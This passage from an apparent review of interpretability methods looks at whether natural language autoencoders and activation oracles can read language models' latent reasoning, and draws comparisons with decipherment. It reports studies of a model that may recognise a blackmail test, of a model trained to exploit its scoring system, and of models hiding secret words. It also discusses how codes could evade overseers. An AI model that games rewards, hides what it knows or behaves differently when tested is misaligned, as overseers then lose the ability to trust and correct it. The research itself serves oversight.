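where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between the two. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

To report progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

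variance explained = 1 − (L ÷ error from guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore gave both models preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and listed what a language model might be considering at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to convert activations into these lists, and the other model learned to convert the lists back into activations. After this stage, the reconstructed activations explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the originals. The main training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

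The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "baking" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about baking. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the loss would be the same. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The descriptions stay in English because of the warm start and a penalty for drifting away from it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the training is a reconstruction game of the kind used to study emergent communication, so the verbalizer and reconstructor can settle on any code that allows accurate reconstruction.

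### Changing the description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the target did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

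The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contained it. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, odd answers became more common than with a random vector. The researchers took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about its reward.

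The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that adding the vector may have worked like adding a line to the instructions that announced a penalty for even numbers. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a vector with the intended effect, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate.

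### Is the description a private code?

If the verbalizer and reconstructor were passing hidden information through word choice, rewording a description should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

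Denamganaï ran a similar test on an autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He had another model rewrite the descriptions, and measured how far the reconstruction moved as a share of the distance to a description of a different conversation. The median rewrite moved it 2.1% of that distance, while shuffling the words moved it about 15%. A few rewrites moved it much further for no visible reason, but most of the information was evidently in the ordinary meaning of the text.

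### True themes, false details

A description in ordinary English can still be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 report by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, claims about Opus 4.6's activations were correct 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of the text, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave some other detail.

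Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more. Neither sign is reliable for a single claim, so they recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, was less cautious and presented a method that "does speak for itself".

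The smaller autoencoders that Anthropic released confabulate even more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about a text from the description alone and pick the text's true continuation from ten options. They then gave the same model the text and had it check each claim in the description.

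| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very useful for recognising a text even if most of its claims about the text are unsupported. The standard used in the last column may be slightly too strict, since an activation also reflects what the model expects to come next, which the text doesn't state. But that can't explain errors like the one where a text gave a singer's real name and the description gave three different wrong names.

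Denamganaï's main experiment shows why good reconstruction doesn't prevent such errors. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the reconstruction from the correct description with those from descriptions of eight other conversations. The correct description's reconstruction was closer to the real activation in all 320 comparisons. He then compared each description with versions that changed a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The correct description gave the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing.

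The geometry explains this result. The reconstruction from a correct description typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows to only about

√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees.

Training barely penalizes a verbalizer for a false detail that increases the error by only 0.06 degrees. Slightly rewording a true description increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much.

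It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude autoencoders trained. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But right and left cancel out, so the best single guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be pointing either right or up, "horizontal" leaves only right. On the three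 models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that rewarding the verbalizer for well-supported claims raised its score by changing which sentences counted towards it, without making the descriptions better supported. The paper instead trains the target model so that chosen information is easy to decode. New autoencoders then described that information faithfully in a controlled setting, but this method requires a developer to know in advance what an overseer will want to read.

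### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

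Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in three ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any description referred to a test.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | More suspicion in tests | More than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions |
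| Add or subtract a vector for "being tested" | More or less suspicion | As expected in all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Less suspicion | Equal or lower in all eleven tests |

In seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The descriptions therefore reflected some difference that did not appear in the written reasoning.

The percentages mean little because only one description out of 50 has to mention a test. A rate of 5% could arise if only about one description in a thousand did so. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, it found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence.

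Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing something else, such as artificial prompts or benchmark formats, would have changed in the same way. This is a fair objection to the word "believes". An overseer can still use the results to learn which tests a model represents as artificial, but they don't show that the model behaved well because it represented the situation as a possible test.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

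Overseers of latent reasoning most need to know whether a verbalizer can recover steps that a model never wrote down. Researchers tested this in 2026 on about 900 competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. They made Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answer immediately, then read the activation at the last token before the answer. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which improved the answers a little.

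Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. Many problems were evidently too hard to solve in one pass, so there may have been no reasoning to find in those cases. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, and each model solved 45 of them. Several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description revealed the method, the intermediate values, the answer and a coherent path from one to the next.

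One of the best descriptions came from a problem that asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Another description, from a problem that asked for the number of diagonals in an octagon, gave the correct formula and the answer, 20, but Gemma may have memorized that answer.

Such clear cases were rare. Most descriptions mixed plausible methods and numbers with irrelevant ones. They often included the model's answer, but among so many others that a reader couldn't tell which number it was. Hints of a method or an intermediate value were fairly common on problems the models solved, but coherent chains of steps were not.

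Even these hints could appear if a verbalizer recovered roughly what the problem was and what the answer would be, then invented plausible steps between them. This would also explain why the descriptions made more sense when the answer was right, since it is easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer than to a wrong one.

However, the descriptions restated the problems so vaguely that it is hard to see how the verbalizer could have calculated the right intermediate values from them. Still, it may have recovered more of the problem than it wrote down.

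Reconstruction didn't settle whether the descriptions contained real reasoning. If they did, they should have led to better reconstructions than descriptions made up from the problem and the answer, but the researchers found no such advantage. Qwen's autoencoder did especially badly on these problems. Of the reconstructions for the 39 easier problems Qwen solved, only 10 beat a single fixed vector, although most did after the researchers corrected a shared bias.

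Wrong answers provide a harder test, because a translator using only the problem would not obviously make the same mistake. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two had descriptions that pointed fairly clearly to a particular mistake. One problem was to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description referred to pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number.

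When the researchers edited that description to state the problem correctly and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the right answer. This looks like the rabbit and mouse result from the poetry experiment, but further checks undermined it. Opus 4.7 could guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when asked to make up a description. Across 65 promising problems, edits to the right description corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a different problem corrected 10. Steering in almost any direction was apparently enough to move Gemma off some wrong answers. This objection applies less to the poetry experiment, because steering in a random direction is very unlikely to produce "mouse".

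### Who did the multiplication?

A verbalizer is a capable language model in its own right, so it could finish a calculation that the target had only begun. Another experimenter looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B, which writes the answer to a multiplication one digit at a time. For 7 × 24 = 168, the descriptions gave a different product before each digit:

| Next digit | Product in the description |
|---|---|
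| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

In the products, 90.5% of the digits tested were correct and in the right place, compared with 15% when the experimenter shuffled the descriptions. This looks like a strange but orderly method of multiplying.

Qwen had probably not finished computing the digit by layer 20, the layer the verbalizer was reading. A linear probe on that layer identified the next digit only 51% of the time, although the right digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time. In a patching test, copying in activations from another multiplication rarely changed the answer at layer 20 but reliably did by layer 24. The verbalizer therefore seems to have done part of the computation itself, perhaps by choosing among a few digits to which Qwen had already narrowed the answer.

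The experimenter then looked at harder multiplications that Qwen got wrong. For the 137 digits Qwen got wrong, the descriptions contained the same wrong digit 88 times and the correct digit once. A verbalizer that did the whole calculation well would have shown the correct digit more often. But this verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen and may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A verbalizer built from a model better at multiplication would be a stronger test, because a mistake in its descriptions would be much more likely to come from the target model.

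Editing the descriptions produced no evidence for the orderly method. When the experimenter replaced the digit in a description and put the activation reconstructed from the edited text into Qwen, the output changed to the new digit only about 5% of the time.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether a text is positive. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after an activation.

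They tested their oracles on information missing from the prompt. Twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In another test, models learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle read their activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained version was right about 5% of the time on the open models. The oracles rarely expressed doubt, so a user couldn't easily tell the correct answers from the many wrong ones.

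An autoencoder needs no known answers, and its output can include things that nobody thought to ask about. An oracle is easier to direct, but it can guess an answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, it output a made-up story about memorable brand names.

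In the mathematics test, an oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote cleaner solutions than the autoencoders did, but some were coherent solutions to a different problem that happened to have the same answer. When the researchers let the oracle read activations from the problem itself, it wrote a solution even if the target model had got the problem wrong.

This is an example of text inversion, in which a verbalizer recovers the text from the activations and answers from that text alone. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper improves oracle training by using better conversations and activations from several layers and positions at once, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better basic training task.

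### Telling a reading from a guess

Kircher found religious ideas in a pharaoh's name because he expected to find them. A verbalizer also starts out biased, because the warm start trains it on Claude's guesses. Zhang and Turner tested how far training on the loss corrects this bias. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but dropped it within 100 rounds of the main training, because it took up space and revealed nothing about the activation.

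Zhang and Turner then had Claude make its guesses false but related to the text. The verbalizer that started from these guesses eventually explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 of one with a normal start, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Only 7.6% of the normal verbalizer's claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21% after the warm start. Training thus removes expectations that don't help reconstruction, but can leave false ones that happen to carry information. Much of the reconstruction may depend on the last few words of the text, which even the false descriptions usually quoted correctly. Zhang and Turner used one small model and less training data than Anthropic, so the exact figures may not apply to larger autoencoders.

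Overseers could test verbalizers the way the 1857 trial tested cuneiform translators, by training them separately on the same target and comparing their outputs. Zhang and Turner's two verbalizers would have disagreed, which would have exposed a problem that was not visible in the variance explained. Agreement would be less conclusive if the verbalizers had started from the same guesses. The 1857 trial had a similar weakness, because its four translators had learned from one another's publications.

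A more direct test compares descriptions of activations with guesses from a reader that never sees the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in this case and three other published cases from an account of the behaviour alone. The descriptions may still have saved time, but these cases are poor evidence that the descriptions revealed something otherwise hidden.

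The same study measured the benefit on thousands of unplanned behaviours. For instance, Gemma misstated the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with an autoencoder or an oracle than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the study doesn't show how much a perfect verbalizer would have helped.

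Verbalizers are most useful when they report information that could not be guessed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from a made-up Oxford study to exploit supposed flaws in its scoring system. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study even when the prompt was unrelated, and auditing agents that used the verbalizer could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so the information about the study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it was describing.

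*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using verbalizers trained only on the original models. These verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve altered copies that were hiding the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used a verbalizer to describe the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested. Hints in the conversation might have given away some of these words, so the fairest comparison is with a reader that sees only the hints. The oracle test with fictional people doesn't have this weakness, because no one can infer a person's favourite food from a name alone.

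## Where does the comparison with scripts and agent codes fail?

Someone trying to read latent reasoning can run experiments that were impossible for Ventris. But a model's latent vectors may lack features that helped him, because they only have to be useful to the model, whereas Linear B recorded a language that people learned as children and spoke to one another.

### What a decipherer never had

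Researchers can have a model produce as many latent vectors as their computing power allows, so the supply of text is practically unlimited. But extra text rules out wrong readings only if signs keep their meanings from one text to the next, and neural agents invent some codes in which the meanings change.

Researchers also choose the prompts, so they know what each piece of reasoning is about. For most Linear B words, scholars had at best a picture and a number. But knowing the prompt makes it easy to guess the reasoning without decoding it, as one activation oracle apparently did.

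Researchers can rerun a model with one detail of the problem changed, whereas the decipherers of Linear B could not ask a clerk at Pylos to rewrite an account with one more tripod. Researchers can also alter a vector partway through a model's calculation to test whether the answer depends on it. A changed answer is weak evidence that it does unless random edits of the same size have less effect.

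Researchers with access to the weights also have the whole mechanism that produced the text. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they can know almost everything about the algorithm an AI system runs, which nobody can do for a human brain. But researchers can have every parameter without understanding what the parameters do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, an analysis can correctly identify one cause of a behaviour without showing whether there are others.

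Finally, most of these codes come from models that first learned human language, and the codes researchers have read best also come from training on written solutions. This may be the biggest advantage, but a developer could lose it by rewarding models only for correct answers.

### Languages that every child had to learn

Children learn a language from a limited sample of sentences, and their speech later becomes the sample for other children. Researchers call this process iterated learning. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) tested what it does to an invented language.

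The experiment used 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements, and gave each picture a random label of two to four syllables. The first participant studied 14 of the pictures with their labels, then typed a label for each of the 27. These answers became the language for the next participant, who studied a new random selection, and so on through ten people. The participants thought they were copying an alien language, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

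The researchers ran two experiments, each with four chains of ten people. In the second, they removed ambiguous examples. If a label had come to apply to several pictures, the next person studied it with only one of them.

| Experiment | Different labels at the start | After ten people | Average fall in copying error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous labels allowed | 27 | 2 to 5 | 0.75 |
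| Ambiguous examples removed | 27 | 12 to 23 | 0.43 |

The languages in the first experiment became easy to learn by losing distinctions. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had different labels depending on their shape. Some later participants reproduced every label correctly, including labels they had never been shown, but the language could no longer express colour.

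In the second experiment, losing distinctions no longer helped a language survive. One chain developed labels with separate parts for colour, shape and movement, with one exception. Nobody designed this system, and the participants didn't know the researchers were removing examples. In later experiments, people also had to communicate using the language they had learned. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that these languages became more structured and easier to learn too.

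Kober's method relied on comparing words whose parts recurred. A network reading its own notes is under much less pressure to develop this kind of structure, because no newcomer has to learn the code from a few examples. An irregular convention can therefore persist as long as it works.

Limited memory may be enough to produce structure. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall sequences one by one, then gave the recalled sequences to the next person. Reusable chunks like those in language emerged, although nobody was using the sequences to communicate. A model also has limited capacity and must handle problems it hasn't seen, so its code probably has some regularity. But the sequences in the experiment still passed from person to person, so it doesn't show that structure can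 arise without new learners.

A developer could add new learners by regularly training a fresh network to use a small sample of the model's latent vectors and favouring codes that this network learns quickly. In the agent experiments, newcomers generally learned compositional codes faster than other codes. The developer would also have to keep rewarding correct answers. Otherwise, the code might become simple by losing information, as the first set of alien languages did.

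### Vectors have no gaps between signs

The clerks who wrote Linear B kept their signs apart, so Bennett at least knew there were separate signs to find. A vector of 4,096 numbers isn't visibly divided into signs, and it can represent several things at once.

Researchers disagree about where in a vector to look for each piece of content. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes three main hypotheses. Each piece of content might have its own numbers in the vector, have its own direction (which can combine many numbers), or lie in a more complicated, curved region. Most methods for reading activations assume that each piece of content has its own direction.

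Even a vector of only two numbers can be ambiguous. Suppose the model represents "3 boxes" as (1, 0), "4 pens in each" as (0, 1) and "12 pens" as (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) could then represent the first two facts together or only the third. This ambiguity is usually less severe in a vector with thousands of numbers, because it has room for many directions that hardly overlap.

Researchers can look for the divisions by experiment, though. They can replace the part of an activation that lies along one direction and see what changes, as they did with the chains of facts in looped models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that no pretrained large language model was known to use content stored in a curved region, although researchers had found a case in small networks trained to repeat sequences. This is encouraging, but most searches have used tools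 that can find only directions.

### A key that may expire

A decipherment of Linear B stays valid because the tablets don't change, but a model's code may change whenever its developer trains a new version. Ordinary models already have this problem to some extent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an edit that steers one model may not work on another. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, even written reasoning drifted differently from one training run to the next.

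The alien languages suggest that part of a key might survive. In the chain with three-part labels, the general system was in place by the sixth person and lasted until the end, but individual parts disappeared or changed meaning. A dictionary based on the sixth person's labels would have been partly wrong by the ninth, though it would still have shown a reader which differences to look for.

Unlike a decipherer, an overseer can also create a bilingual text on demand. Giving the same prompts to the old model and the new one produces pairs of vectors, so a computer doesn't have to match two unpaired collections as vec2vec did. If a linear map is enough, the overseer can find it with ordinary algebra. This works only if both models reach the same intermediate results at corresponding steps. A new model that solves the problem differently would have to be deciphered separately.

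Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Overseers could use such a test to decide whether a key from an older model is worth trying on a new one. They would still have to check the key, but that should take much less work than finding one from scratch.

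### Concepts with no human word

A model may also use ideas that people have never needed to name. Chess is a good place to look for them because people have studied it for centuries and programs now play it far better than any person. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

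Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a worse one, *z*⁻. They looked for a vector *v* with as few non-zero numbers as possible that consistently gave the preferred continuation a higher score:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that patterns from human games could describe just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

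The grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to get it there, first moving it to another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the advance, White would have been losing.

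Schut and colleagues struggled to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Even so, the grandmaster who studied it improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. People can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

The evidence is limited, because performance improved on only eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers tested for this with the weaker program by teaching it from random AlphaZero positions, but they didn't run the same test with human players. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but others may have been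 too hard to teach. Chess players can also learn from the best move in a position, whereas an overseer who learned to recognise a concept in a model's reasoning might still not know whether it was harmful.

But unfamiliar training doesn't always lead to unfamiliar concepts. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, even though it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that probes for human concepts were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers of another chess network but less accurate in deeper ones. The deeper layers may combine these concepts into new ones, or store them in a form the probes can't detect.

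Researchers can also try to close the gap by giving a model's concept a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a small Google model. They trained only the vector for each word, using example answers that shared a quality, such as being one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. If the description was right, the answers should have the same quality.

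Across seven concepts, the new words moved the answers 92% of the way from the model's normal behaviour to the examples, and the descriptions moved them 83%. But the word for answers that used "like" very often moved them all the way, while its description moved them only 32%. A model can therefore respond correctly to a word that it can't describe well.

Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, also became much briefer. In this context, "lack" seems to work something like "short" for both models, though no English speaker would use it that way. The researchers found this by testing the word's effect, and its dictionary definition would have misled them.

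These experiments started with qualities the researchers could already demonstrate. To name a concept in latent reasoning, they would first have to collect examples of it, as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

### Can rival translations fit all the evidence?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is never a single correct translation. In his best-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and translates it as "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the word could refer to any of the three.

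The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai". Quine replied that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit "rabbit part" too. Any piece of evidence can fit a rival translation if the translator changes the translations of enough other words and phrases.

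Noam Chomsky objected that the uncertainty Quine saw in translation was just the usual uncertainty of science, where any set of data fits more than one theory. But Quine thought that even someone who knew the whole truth about nature would still be free to choose between translations, and so there is no fact about which one is right.

This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as evidence. Quine counted only a speaker's observable behaviour, such as saying "yes" or "no" in particular circumstances. In 1974 David Lewis, who had also described the signalling game, asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from complete knowledge of him as a physical system. Lewis admitted that this wasn't a real-life task, but Chalmers argues that it is much closer to one for AI, because researchers can inspect a system's internal states and find out what it would do in other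 circumstances.

This access does rule out some rival readings. In the CODI example, a vector held 8, the number of people on a team, and the next step doubled it. One reader might take the vector to mean "the team has 8 members", and another "the number to double is 8". Both readings predict the same effect if a researcher replaces 8 with 10 in this problem. The researcher could tell them apart with a new problem in which the team size matters but is never doubled.

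Complete access doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, though. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute simple logical functions and checked every possible explanation of certain kinds. One network computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Two different algorithms matched this network perfectly when the researchers swapped internal values between runs, and each algorithm matched it in several places.

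The task's simplicity probably contributed to this result. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, much like a wrong reading of a five-sign Indus seal. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, because it could be good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does.

A larger task doesn't help if the reader has too much freedom. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping will make any network appear to carry out any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In one experiment, they used very flexible mappings on language models whose parameters were still random. The models couldn't do the task, yet the swaps produced the predicted result 100% of the time. The match came from the mapping, just as a decipherer who can choose a new value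 for every sign can read almost anything into a text. The problem disappears if researchers allow only linear mappings, but then they may miss information that the model stores in another form.

Chalmers describes two common principles for deciding what an internal state represents. One is based on the state's causes, as probing is, and the other on its effects, as patching is. Neither is enough by itself, but a reading that passes both tests leaves fewer alternative interpretations.

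Quine's rival translations may not matter much to an overseer, because they fit all possible behaviour and choosing the wrong one would never lead to a wrong prediction. A more practical danger is a reading that fits every test so far but fails in a new situation. More varied tests can reduce this danger, whether or not Quine was right about meaning.

### Each step and its counterpart

Reading a code that training has shaped to mislead its reader is a different problem from reading a script whose writers did not intend to mislead. The table compares the steps in reading Linear B with what researchers can do for latent reasoning when training has not pushed the code to mislead.

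| Step for Linear B | Counterpart in latent reasoning | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the signs to classify the script | Find the format the model uses at each layer and step | Partly, since two lenses can give conflicting readings of one layer |
| Establish the list of signs | List the abstract tokens, or the directions that hold separate contents | Yes for tokens, partly for vectors |
| Find related signs from changing endings | Change one fact in the prompt and see what else changes | Yes, for arithmetic in small models |
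| Use the position of signs in words | Find which latent step holds which result | Yes, for short problems built from templates |
| Fix the first sounds from place names | Match vectors to vocabulary tokens or written solutions | Yes, for models trained on written solutions |
| Identify the language | Show that the steps are ones a person would recognise | Yes for arithmetic and simple chains of facts, uncertain for longer abstract reasoning |
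| Test the reading on new tablets | Predict how an edited vector will change the answer | Yes, but success rates vary widely |
| Use the same values on later finds | Use the same key on the next version of the model | Uncertain, and each new version needs its own check |
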